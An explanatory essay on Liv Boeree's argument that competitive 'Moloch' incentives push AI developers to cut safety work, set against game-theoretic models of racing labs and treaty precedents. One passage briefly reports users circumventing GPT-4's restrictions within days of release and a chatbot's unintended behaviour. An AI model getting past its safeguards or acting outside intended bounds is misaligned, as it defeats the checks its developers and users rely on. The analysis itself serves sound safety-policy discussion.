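# Liv Boeree on Moloch and the AI race

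## What is Moloch, and what changed in Boeree's work in 2023?

Liv Boeree is a British science communicator and former professional poker player who explains catastrophic risk and game theory, the study of competitive decisions, to general audiences. Much of this work concerns Moloch, her name for incentives that push competitors into choices that leave all of them worse off. The name comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. In 2023 she turned much of her attention to the AI race, the competition between developers or countries to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. This was mainly a change of emphasis, since she had voiced concern about AI since 2015 and had already made the Moloch argument on a podcast in August 2022.

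Boeree graduated from the University of Manchester in 2005 with a first-class degree in physics with astrophysics, and planned to do a doctorate. She told the cardiologist Eric Topol, in *Liv Boeree*, that student debt led her to apply for television game shows instead, and that one of them taught poker to beginners who then played for a single £100,000 prize. She lost but kept playing poker. In 2010 she won the European Poker Tour's main event in Sanremo, worth €1.25 million, and in 2017 she won a World Series of Poker bracelet. She is the only woman to have won both titles. In 2014 she co-founded Raising for Effective Giving, which encourages poker players to donate to cost-effective charities and had raised more than $14 million by July 2020. The idea came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. She recalled in Hear This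 Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition* that a group of Swiss philosophers had brought the movement's arguments to her circle of players. She left professional poker in November 2019.

### From child sacrifice to game theory

The word Moloch comes from the Hebrew Bible, mainly Leviticus, which forbids Israelites to give their children to Moloch. Readers traditionally took Moloch to be a Canaanite god. Since 1935, a growing number of scholars have argued that the word means a kind of sacrifice and that no such god existed.

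In *Liv Boeree*, a long interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Boeree described a Canaanite or Carthaginian cult that sacrificed its children to a demon in exchange for the power to win wars. She said she was unsure when this happened or whether the cult ever existed. The Carthaginian part comes from a later tradition that merged the biblical verses with ancient reports about Carthage. The war motive is harder to find in the original sources, and the prohibitions in Leviticus don't mention it. Yet her use of the legend depends on that motive, because the moral she draws is that people gave up what they loved most to win.

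She then said that Moloch went quiet until Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* in 1927. The film's date is right, but Moloch had appeared in earlier literature. Milton made him a warrior among the rebel angels in *Paradise Lost* (1667), and Flaubert wrote of sacrifices to him in *Salammbô* (1862). In Lang's film, the hero goes beneath a wealthy city, finds the machine that keeps it running while harming its workers, and sees the machine turn into a demon that swallows them. Allen Ginsberg credited the film with influencing the Moloch section of his poem "Howl". Boeree placed the poem in the 1960s, but Ginsberg wrote it in 1954 and 1955, read it in San Francisco in October 1955 and published it the next year. These errors don't affect her argument, which draws little on the myth and comes almost entirely from Alexander.

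Alexander, whose essay appeared on 30 July 2014, thought it too narrow to read Ginsberg's Moloch as capitalism, as many readers do. He used the name to answer the question of who keeps a system going when everyone inside it hates it. He worked through fourteen cases, among them arms races, fish farmers who pollute a shared lake, cancer cells and the US Congress, and found one pattern behind the worst of them. Competitors pursue some goal, and a chance arises to do better at it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance pull ahead, and the rest must follow or drop out. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the thing they gave up is gone. Boeree told Fridman that the essay might be her favourite piece of writing, and she told Hear This Idea that Alexander was the first to describe Moloch in terms of game theory.

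Alexander and Boeree use the demon differently. Alexander pictured the system as a being with a will so that readers would notice how little will it has, since nobody is in control. Boeree wants a villain, and in Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), she said that it helps to have a bad guy with a name and a face, like the last opponent in a video game. That makes it easier to rally people around the idea, but it may also lead them to look for someone to blame, even though by her own account most of the damage comes from people who follow the rules of a badly designed game and wish nobody harm.

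### The trap, and a test for healthy competition

A Moloch trap, formally called a multipolar trap, is a situation in which many competitors each gain by making a harmful choice, but all lose once everyone makes it. Boeree usually illustrates it with a crowd seated in a sloped stadium, where everyone can see. A few people near the front stand up to get a better view. The people directly behind them would prefer not to block anyone, but they can no longer see, so they stand too, and this continues row by row until the whole crowd is standing. Nobody sees better than at the start, and everyone has to stand for the rest of the show. Anyone who sits down alone loses their view, and the crowd is too large and noisy to arrange for everyone to sit down together.

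Even an agreement may not hold. On Hear This Idea, Boeree retold Alexander's example of fish farmers who share a lake. Every farmer earns more if they all install costly filters, because clean water yields more fish. But once the filters are in place, each farmer can save money by quietly switching theirs off. If enough of them do, the lake becomes polluted again.

Boeree credits competition with much of human progress. One of her examples of healthy competition is the rival teams at the physics laboratory CERN that raced to find the Higgs boson and then checked each other's results. She told Clearer Thinking that competition is healthy when the reward to the individual matches the good of the whole. By that test, a contest between social media companies to build the most addictive product is unhealthy, but a contest to teach people about complicated subjects while keeping their conversations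 friendly would be healthy.

The same contest can slide from one condition to the other. Boeree thinks the Olympics are good for the world on the whole, but they tempt athletes to take drugs. She noted that a runner who gives each of thirty opponents only a 5% chance of doping should still expect that somebody is doing it. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one opponent is doping is about 79%. A runner who reasons this way no longer believes the race is fair and finds it easier to justify cheating too. Boeree said such a slide is likely when players have poor information about what their rivals are doing, prizes are large, penalties are small, there is no governing body, and there are many players.

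The weak point of the test is the phrase "the good of the whole". Boeree admitted that it calls for moral philosophy and relied on the intuition that most people can tell a good outcome from a bad one. They often can, but the answer also depends on who counts as part of the whole. A price war hurts every seller and helps every customer, so it matches Alexander's pattern of competitors who all end up worse off but may still pass Boeree's test. Who counts also matters for AI, where a race could be bad for the companies, for everyone else, or for both.

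### What came before 2023

Boeree had spoken publicly about the risks of AI since 2015, and by March 2017 a poker news site had run an article on her views about its dangers. Her first video on Moloch, released in 2021, dealt with a smaller subject, the Instagram beauty filters that alter a face at the touch of a button. She told Fridman she chose it because she had felt the pull of the filters herself while trying to build a following. On Clearer Thinking, she described uploading a photograph she liked, applying a filter, then looking back at the original and finding she no longer liked it. More attractive pictures bring more likes and followers, so anyone competing for an audience has a reason to use the filters, and those who hold out fall behind. The trap has the same structure as the stadium example. Boeree believes most people would have refused to start if they could have seen where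 it led, though this is a guess, and she cited no survey to support it.

By the summer of 2022, Boeree was working on a second video, to be called "The Attention Wars", about news outlets and influencers who compete for engagement and find that anger attracts the most. She planned to end the series with a counterpart to Moloch named Win-Win, and was already thinking of a podcast with the same name.

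Boeree discussed the AI race twice in her Lex Fridman Podcast interview, which aired on 24 August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. She first raised it while listing threats to humanity that Moloch drives. After naming biological weapons, which states build because their enemies might, she added, with some hedging, the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. About an hour later she made the argument in full. She said that ten years earlier DeepMind had been alone in the field and there was little to worry about. Then other companies started up, and whichever of them put speed ahead of safety would be more likely to build AGI first. She saw no clean solution, because Western governments could stop only the companies within their reach.

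She was also more torn than she would later sound. She said the prospect of AGI excited her some mornings. The best argument she knew for building it quickly was that humanity might need something that wise to escape its Moloch traps at all. She spoke warmly of the people she knew at DeepMind and was reassured that they understood game theory.

AI was not the main subject of the interview. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's outline of the conversation, which lasted more than three and a half hours, the chapter on Moloch runs for 29 minutes and the chapter on AI for about ten.

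### The appearances of 2023

On 16 March 2023, Boeree was the guest on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The episode, *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023), began with Moloch and beauty filters, then covered the incentives around scientific citations and the design of new institutions. The last part, from about the 34th minute, was about AI and ended with a segment on its acceleration.

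In the same month, Boeree discussed AI at greater length with Daniel Schmachtenberger in *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, part of her video series. Schmachtenberger is a founding member of the Consilience Project, which aims to improve public discussion of catastrophic risks. Boeree had already credited him in 2022 with her description of Moloch as the "generator function" of existential risk, the common process that produces many separate dangers. About 23 minutes of their hour and a half went to AI, under chapter headings that included Moloch as the driver of AI development and the prospects for cooperation. That is a large increase from ten minutes in three and a half hours, though chapter lengths are a crude measure because hosts and guests shape a conversation together.

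In May, Boeree spoke on stage with Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, at the Summit At Sea conference. They discussed the incentives common to climate change, political polarisation, the spread of nuclear weapons and the race to AGI.

It gave its name to her next major talk. In October Boeree spoke at a TED event devoted to AI, and TED put the recording online on 9 November as Boeree (2023), *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*. According to a summary posted with *TED talk on Moloch and AI*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, she opened with beauty filters and sensational news, then moved on to pollution and finally to AI companies that might sacrifice safety to stay ahead. The opening examples had been the subjects of her first videos. She also suggested ways out.

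The Clearer Thinking interview appeared on 2 November, a week before the TED recording. Its guest note described Boeree's main focus at the time as the risks of AI and other fast-moving technologies, whereas Fridman had introduced her fourteen months earlier as an educator on game theory, physics, complexity and life. She still talked about other problems, and when the host asked whether Moloch lay behind the world's biggest ones, she listed the race to AGI alongside climate change, the clearing of the Amazon and the decay of trust online.

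The Topol interview was evidently recorded in January 2024, although its transcript is dated 8 January 2023, which would make it the earliest item in the sequence. In the interview, Topol mentions having met Boeree at the TED meeting in October, and the two discuss the brief dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Topol published the conversation on 13 January 2024.

### What prompted the change

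Boeree has explained where her ideas came from more often than why she turned to AI when she did. She says Alexander's essay gave her the framework, but she had been working with it since at least 2021. She also says the first video was about beauty filters because of her own experience with them. Neither the essay nor that experience explains why she turned to AI in 2023.

The growing number of competitors is a better candidate, because Boeree gives it as a reason to worry about AI in particular. On Clearer Thinking, she said that DeepMind had the race to itself until OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined, and that each new competitor made it harder to spend on safety. She had given Fridman nearly the same account the year before. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so most of the competition she described existed before her work changed in 2023. It explains why she was concerned,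 but only part of why she became more outspoken.

The remaining explanation is the technology itself. ChatGPT reached the public three months after the Fridman interview, and OpenAI released its successor model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023, two days before the Future of Life Institute published its episode. The closest thing to a stated reason is in the description of Schmachtenberger and Boeree's conversation, which mentions "recent advancements in AI" that were about to put the economic system under new pressure, but names no product. The link to ChatGPT and GPT-4 is therefore an inference from timing, though a fairly safe one. Two explanations fit that timing, and both are probably true. Boeree may have found the danger more urgent once the products were out. Organisers also wanted speakers on AI in 2023, as they had not in 2022, and a TED event devoted to the subject would have asked her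 for a talk about AI in any case.

The most personal reason concerns a remark by Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. In February 2023, as Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Nadella said he hoped Google would respond, and added, "I want people to know we made them dance." Boeree quoted the line in her TED talk without naming him. She told Topol that it struck her because it reminded her of herself in her early twenties, when she was learning poker and needed an almost psychopathic willingness to go for an opponent's throat. She does not regret that attitude in poker, where the game has clear limits, everyone has chosen to play and little harm reaches outsiders. Building AGI has none of those protections, so she does not want the people doing it to share that attitude.

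The remark fits a change in how she described the people in charge. In 2022 she had described Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook as being at the mercy of Moloch like everyone else. By January 2024 she was telling Topol that the AI race posed two problems. The first was the incentives, which would trap even perfectly enlightened leaders, and the second was the mindset of some of the leaders, whom she suspected of competing for the sake of it. She said she still deeply respected several of the others. Nadella's line gave her an example of the second problem. She had put the race argument to Fridman more than five months before Nadella spoke, so his line cannot be its source.

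## How does Boeree argue that competition makes AI less safe?

Boeree looks at the AI race from the position of a chief executive. As more companies try to build AGI, each has more rivals that might get there first. Safety takes time, because a company has to test a system and fix the problems it finds before release. The executive may want to put safety first but suspects that some rivals won't, and that going slowly will only let a less careful company win. So the executive speeds up. The rivals reason the same way, and they all cut what Boeree, talking to Topol, called "the slow boring stuff", such as safety checks and evaluations.

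In her TED talk, Boeree said that the companies also compete for computing power, funding and talented researchers, and that most of them have to satisfy investors who want quick returns. She told Clearer Thinking that the rewards are so large that a company struggles to pursue both progress and safety.

Much of Boeree's argument rests on the claim that care takes time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also claims that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, and adds that a race would draw time and resources away from alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. This is plausible, but it doesn't apply to all safety work. Customers dislike a chatbot that ignores instructions or insults them, so companies have a commercial reason to fix such faults. Boeree's argument is strongest for dangers that customers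 wouldn't notice, or that fall on people who aren't customers.

### If alignment were easy

Boeree told Topol that if powerful AI were "trivially easy" to align with the best of humanity, she would welcome more competition, because everyone would get the benefits sooner. She objects to speed because she thinks AI development is heading in the wrong direction. Someone who thinks alignment is easy could accept everything she says about incentives and still want the race to go faster.

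Her evidence that it isn't easy was GPT-4. She said that OpenAI tested the model for six months and worked hard to keep it within bounds, but that within three days of release users had found ways around its restrictions and its unintended behaviour had reached the front page of *The New York Times*. (She may have been remembering the paper's story about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 but came out a month before GPT-4's own release.) The episode supports her condition, since a capable company tried to control a system and failed to foresee what thousands of users would do with it. It is much weaker evidence about competition, because OpenAI spent those six months testing in the middle of a race, and a company with no rivals might have missed the same faults.

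She also fears that language models, which make expert knowledge easier to get, will make it easier for someone to use biology to cause mass death. She had no answer to how a society could limit that kind of help without giving somebody control over what everyone may read. This danger would exist even if there were only one AI company, but competition would add to it by leaving less time for checks and requiring more companies' safeguards to hold.

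### A race between two labs

An invented example, not taken from the works cited here, shows when these incentives form a trap. Two equally good labs compete for a prize worth 10, and each can either take care or rush. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a lab that rushes alone always wins. Nothing goes wrong if both take care. If the winner has rushed, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize and causes each lab to lose a further amount, D. A lab that rushes alone can therefore expect 8 − 0.2D on average.

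| What the labs do | Expected result if D = 10 | Expected result if D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 5 each | 5 each |
| Only one rushes | 6 for that lab, −2 for the other | 4 for that lab, −4 for the other |
| Both rush | 2 each | 0 each |

When D is 10, each lab does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Rushing earns 6 instead of 5 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of −2 against a rival that rushes. Both labs therefore rush and get 2 each, although each would have got 5 if both had taken care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Boeree told Clearer Thinking that Moloch usually involves a version with many players.

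When D is 20, a lab with a careful rival does better to take care as well, because it gets 5 instead of 4. If the rival rushes, the lab does better to rush too. This is an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if confident that the other will. The game becomes this type when D rises above 15. Trust can then keep both labs from rushing, but they may need a lot of it. When D is 20, a lab should take care only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will.

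### Is it really an arms race?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which the research group AI Impacts published in December 2022, Katja Grace argued that people who call AI development an arms race are assuming a prisoner's dilemma, and that the real payoffs may be different. She compared three games. In an ordinary arms race, weapons cost one unit and a player with more of them takes the other's ten units, so both players always build. In what she called the suicide race, everything is destroyed if anyone builds, so nobody has a reason to. In the third game, there is a 50% chance of destruction if anyone builds, and each player wants to do whatever the other does.

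Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a more realistic setting. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. The paper compares two simple strategies, racing and holding back. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. At middling levels either can be stable, and at high levels only holding back is.

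The two-lab example also supports Grace's point, since raising D from 10 to 20 changes the game the labs are playing without changing who competes or how fast they can go. A greater chance of disaster has the same effect. With D at 10, a lab that estimated the chance at more than 25% would no longer want to rush against a careful rival.

Even in an assurance game, two labs that are already rushing can stay stuck, because neither gains by slowing down alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that the size of the disaster has no bearing on the decision to wait or deploy, because it enters every player's payoff equally and cancels out. In the two-lab example, that is true only for a lab that is certain its rival will rush, since it gains 4 by rushing however large D is. D matters a great deal to a lab that is unsure. If D were 100, a 20% chance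 that the rival was taking care would be enough to justify taking care too.

Grace also doubted that a player should always rush when the other side does. In another model from the AI Impacts essay, half of one side's safety work also protects the other side. Unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom in this model, and a player who invests fully in safety has no chance of finishing first. Even if the rival invests nothing in safety, the player does best to invest fully in it, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than the lost chance of winning.

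Shared safety work can help or hurt in the two-lab example. Suppose one careful lab's published research halves the danger posed by a rushed winner, from 20% to 10%. If D is above 40, each lab does better by taking care, whatever its rival does, and the trap disappears. But if D is between 15 and 40, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, because each lab is tempted to rush and rely on the other's safety research.

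Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, partly because a player that races makes its opponents more likely to race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compared AI developers to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their gates without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers, because they fear an enemy will get the treasure first. She argued that people can race even when racing isn't in their interest.

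That challenges Boeree, who treats the incentive to race as real. If Grace is right, some executives are making a mistake, and convincing them of the danger might do more than changing the rules. Which of them is right depends on facts that are hard to measure. In Time in 2023, Grace listed several, including how much safety a slower pace adds and whether coming second means a small loss or a major disaster.

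### Does adding competitors raise the risk?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned a similar argument into a mathematical model ten years before Boeree's TED talk. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between none and total. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its probability of avoiding disaster.

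Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, where no team gains by being the only one to change its safety level. They did this for three cases, which differ in what the teams know about capabilities.

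The table below shows the results of their formulas for teams with an enmity of 1, when differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

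Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row, which supports the first step of Boeree's argument. But extra teams make disaster less likely when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the best team in a large group is rarely weak.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached a similar result with a model of three labs. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at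 that speed, so these figures aren't forecasts.

The model is more useful for showing why labs race. Each lab gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it adds, and it also wants to win the prize first. Gan attributed about 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, each lab races harder as rivals join. If every lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as rivals join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. A lab that holds back alone reduces risk much less than a rule for everyone would, because its rivals only partly slow down.

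### What should rivals know about each other?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk, which was always lowest in their model when no team knew any capabilities, even its own. This seems to contradict Boeree's statement to Clearer Thinking that Moloch thrives on imperfect information, but she was talking about doping at the Olympics, where the missing information was about compliance with a rule. The teams in the model have no rule to comply with, and learn only how capable their rivals are.

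A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, but it has less reason to if it can see that the rival is keeping an agreement. In the two-lab example, knowing that the other lab is complying could give a lab the 80% confidence it needs. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged this conflict, noting that secrecy about capabilities can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

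If companies agree to slow down, however, they can use a rival's capabilities to judge whether it is complying. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Firms in their model watch each other and adjust, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose a safety level once. The newer model is probably the better guide for companies that interact repeatedly and might agree on a pace, and it supports openness about capabilities.

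Labs could also share the research itself. In Gan's model, labs that publish every finding immediately slow to the pace they would keep if they coordinated, because none can get ahead. Gan added that in practice labs release their findings late and incompletely, and that the findings also reach foreign rivals.

Talking to Clearer Thinking about nuclear weapons, Boeree wondered whether near-perfect knowledge of an opponent would make the situation more or less volatile.

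### The game or the players?

In the TED talk, Boeree named Moloch as the enemy and told her audience not to hate the companies or their chief executives. But she thinks some leaders have the wrong mindset, as her reaction to the Nadella remark showed. She reconciled the two views when she told Clearer Thinking that a Moloch trap often starts with a few people selfish enough to make the harmful choice first, and that the incentives then push everyone else to follow.

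She also said that some traps are harder to escape than others. A Cold War government facing a nuclear-armed enemy had little choice but to arm itself, while an influencer can refuse to use beauty filters. Boeree found that she gained followers by speaking out against them. When she told Topol that even perfectly enlightened leaders would be trapped, she put AI companies close to the Cold War case. The character of the people in those companies still matters, though. On Hear This Idea she repeated a comparison of a corporation's incentives to a psychopath, and added that a company has a conscience only if its people do.

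The model by Armstrong and colleagues includes both explanations, because enmity is a matter of mindset and the number of teams is part of the game. When no team knows any team's capabilities, even its own, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so halving either helps equally. In that case, teams with no enmity take full precautions. This need not contradict Boeree's claim about enlightened leaders, because she was describing a good leader with reckless rivals, while the model gives every team the same enmity.

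The two-lab example can cover her case. Suppose a leader cares only about preventing disaster and knows that the rival will rush. If the danger is 20% whoever wins, joining the rush gains nothing. But if the leader believes that their own rushed system would carry a danger of only 10%, they would expect joining to cut the overall risk from 20% to 15%. A well-meaning leader therefore has a reason to rush only if they believe their company is the safer one, and every company can believe that about itself.

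### Doubts about the danger

Topol told Boeree that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, both expect humans to stay in charge as AI improves. Boeree hoped they were right but had yet to hear a compelling argument from them. With so many lives at stake, including those of people who never agreed to the risk, she wanted nearly airtight proof that AI systems would do what their makers intend. She also said, without either man there to reply, that neither had a good answer when pressed about models that could help someone make a pathogen, and that they fell back on the view that information should be free.

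If they are right that people will stay in control, competition may meet Boeree's own condition for welcoming it. Faster progress would then bring medical and economic benefits sooner. They could also read the GPT-4 episode differently, as users finding faults while the stakes were still low. Boeree accepted that GPT-4 posed no obvious threat to humanity. Few new technologies could meet her standard of proof, but she demands it because the harm could be severe and widespread, even if it is unlikely.

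The disagreement can itself make a race worse, because one lab that sincerely doubts the risk can be enough to start it. In the two-lab example with D at 20, a lab that puts the chance of disaster at 20% will take care if it trusts its rival to do the same. A lab that puts the chance at 5% expects a payoff of 8.5 from rushing alone and only 5 from taking care, so it rushes. The more worried lab can predict this, so it rushes too.

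### Could AGI be the way out?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, Boeree said the best argument she knew for building AGI quickly was that humanity might need it to escape its Moloch traps. She suggested that it could get everyone to change course together, or redesign the system so that the traps no longer form. But she pointed out that the companies trying to build AGI are in a similar trap. She also cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that great intelligence needn't come with great wisdom, so the system might pursue the wrong goals. In her later TED talk, Boeree said that getting AGI right could help humanity escape Moloch's traps and getting it wrong could be catastrophic.

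This is an argument for building AGI eventually. It supports rushing only if other traps are likely to ruin the world first, and Boeree wavered on whether they are. She told Fridman that humanity had millennia to figure things out, then added that some people doubt it can get through the next few decades without such a coordinator.

The argument also weakens one motive for racing. If AGI would free everyone from these traps no matter who built it, a lab would lose little by coming second. It would need to hurry only if it doubted that a rival's AGI would serve everyone as well as its own would.

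## What ways out does Boeree propose, and how have they fared?

Boeree told Clearer Thinking that there are two ways out of a Moloch trap. One is to redesign the rules so that the harmful choice no longer benefits whoever makes it. The other is to make the players see what will happen if everyone acts as they do, in the hope that each will accept a short-term sacrifice for the good of the whole. Both seemed to her "equally impossible, frankly" as ways to stop news outlets from publishing clickbait.

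New rules can work even on selfish players, but persuasion usually has to reach every player. In the two-lab example with D at 10, a fine of more than 4 for rushing would make taking care the better choice whatever the rival did. If both labs were rushing, persuading only one to stop would leave the danger at 20%, because the other would still rush and win.

Boeree still called persuasion one of the most promising approaches. She thinks people are cooperative by nature, and that early human groups kept selfish members in check by gossiping about them, punishing them or throwing them out. Her modern examples were the rejection of slavery and the growing concern for animals. Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, replied that the United States had forced slaveholders to give up slavery, and Boeree accepted the point. Britain also ended slavery in most of its empire by law, with an 1833 act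 that compensated the owners, but campaigners had persuaded the public first. Something similar could happen with AI, since most people have little stake in which company wins.

On Hear This Idea, Boeree said that regulation had been the best tool so far for restraining companies whose profits conflict with the public good. She mentioned casinos and polluting industries, and admitted that the rules had only slowed the damage. She told Clearer Thinking that to escape many traps, people probably need both to understand the trap and to have some mechanism that rewards those who act unselfishly and punishes those who don't.

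### Win-Win and checks that need no trust

Boeree's own contribution is Win-Win, an invented god of healthy competition. Win-Win is playful and mischievous. It enjoys a contest but cooperates much of the time, and unlike Moloch, it knows when to do each. Boeree told Clearer Thinking that she lacked the knowledge to give a mathematically rigorous answer, so she was offering a mindset, which she called her "hand-wavy solution". She linked it to James Carse's book *Finite and Infinite Games*, which contrasts playing to win with playing to keep the game going. She hoped the traps might disappear if enough people adopted the second attitude, but she didn't want to rely on that.

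Win-Win is a reasonable picture of good judgement, but it doesn't help a chief executive find out whether a rival shares it.

Boeree was excited by zero-knowledge protocols, though she said she was no expert on them. They address this problem by letting one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the second party doesn't have to trust the first. Greenberg mentioned a proposal to use related techniques in disarmament, where inspectors could confirm that an object is a nuclear weapon without learning how it works.

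An AI company might similarly prove that it had kept a training run below an agreed size without revealing the model. The proof would cover only the computers the company had declared, so someone would still have to check that it had no others. Chip tracking and inspections, which came up in a later episode of Clearer Thinking, could help with that check.

Greenberg also brought up Kickstarter, the fundraising site that takes people's money only if enough others pledge. AI companies could similarly promise to slow down only if the rest do. That would remove the fear of slowing down alone, which is the main obstacle in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would still gain by breaking its promise later, so the promises would need checks and penalties.

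### The three treaty precedents

Much of Boeree's hope comes from cases in which countries escaped a trap. She cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which led to a ban on ozone-damaging CFCs; the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which reserved the continent for peaceful purposes; and the reduction of nuclear arsenals. Each case differs from AI in what the parties had to give up, how others could check their compliance, and how many had to agree.

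| Case | Was there a substitute? | How could others check? | Who had to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes, other gases and methods | By measuring the air | Almost every country, but few large manufacturers |
| Antarctica | None needed, since there was little to give up | By inspecting any station at any time | Twelve countries at first |
| Nuclear weapons | None needed, since each side kept thousands | By inspections and exchanges of data | Mainly two countries |
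| Advanced AI | No equally capable system that is known to be safe | Partly, through chips and power use, but much safety work is hidden | Several companies in at least two countries |

The Montreal Protocol is the closest match to AI, because CFCs were cheap and companies made money from them. Boeree pointed out on Hear This Idea that manufacturers found ways to build the same products without them. DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986 and went on to sell replacements. The equivalent in AI would be a way to make systems safe without making them less capable or slower to build, which would leave companies little reason to cut corners on safety.

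Cheating on CFCs can also be detected in the atmosphere, whereas an AI company that skips a safety test leaves no such trace. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

The Antarctic Treaty dealt with a contest that had barely begun. Boeree said the continent probably holds plenty of resources, but in 1959 nobody could extract them at a profit. The treaty didn't ban mining, and governments agreed to do so only in 1991. The treaty is therefore a better argument for acting before a race starts than for stopping one in which companies have already invested heavily.

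Boeree told Clearer Thinking that the number of nuclear weapons in the world fell from about 60,000 to about 13,000 in the thirty years to 2023. On Hear This Idea, she gave 60,000 as the peak. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak higher, at about 70,300 in 1986. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated the total for January 2026 at 12,187. That is about 83% below the 1986 peak, a slightly larger fall than Boeree's figures imply.

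But the progress has nearly stopped. Kristensen and colleagues found that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit more recent agreements. The total still falls only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces* that the number of warheads available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745.

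SIPRI expects the total number of nuclear weapons to start rising in the coming years. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Arsenals are also getting harder to check, because Britain and France have stopped publishing the size of theirs. Boeree acknowledged in 2023 that things were getting worse again.

Nuclear cuts were also easier to make than a slowdown in AI would be. The United States and Russia gave up weapons they could spare, and each kept enough to destroy the other. An AI company that slows down may lose its lead.

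The nuclear record offers some support for Boeree's faith in leaders. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar cuts. The Cold War was ending, so Bush took less risk than he would have ten years earlier.

Boeree also praised Argentina for choosing not to develop nuclear weapons and accepting a short-term risk. However, Argentina and its rival Brazil moved away from nuclear weapons together, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites.

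### An appeal to the leaders

In her TED talk, Boeree said that smart regulation might help with AI, but that the people already competing had the most influence. She asked company leaders to acknowledge the risks of their technology and the destructive incentives they face, and to be willing to sacrifice some of their success for the common good. She also suggested that companies compete on their security standards and their dedication to alignment research, which would turn the contest into a race to the top.

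One of her examples of healthy competition was car companies trying to build safer cars. That works partly because buyers can compare crash-test results and usually ride in the cars themselves. Customers can't easily compare how well two AI systems are aligned, and the worst dangers would fall mostly on other people.

When Boeree posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for feedback, a commenter who works on AI alignment and game theory praised it but found the appeal to leaders speculative. Leaders who are willing to stop playing Moloch's game might still achieve nothing, because their companies might fire them. The commenter guessed that the most important factors are how free leaders are to act and what they would lose by acting, perhaps combined with their willingness. On this view, the task is to make it possible for companies to compete on safety rather than to tell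 them they should.

The objection fits Boeree's own account of companies that have to satisfy impatient investors. It also suggests that new rules should come before persuasion, or at least alongside it, because rules reduce the disadvantage of behaving well.

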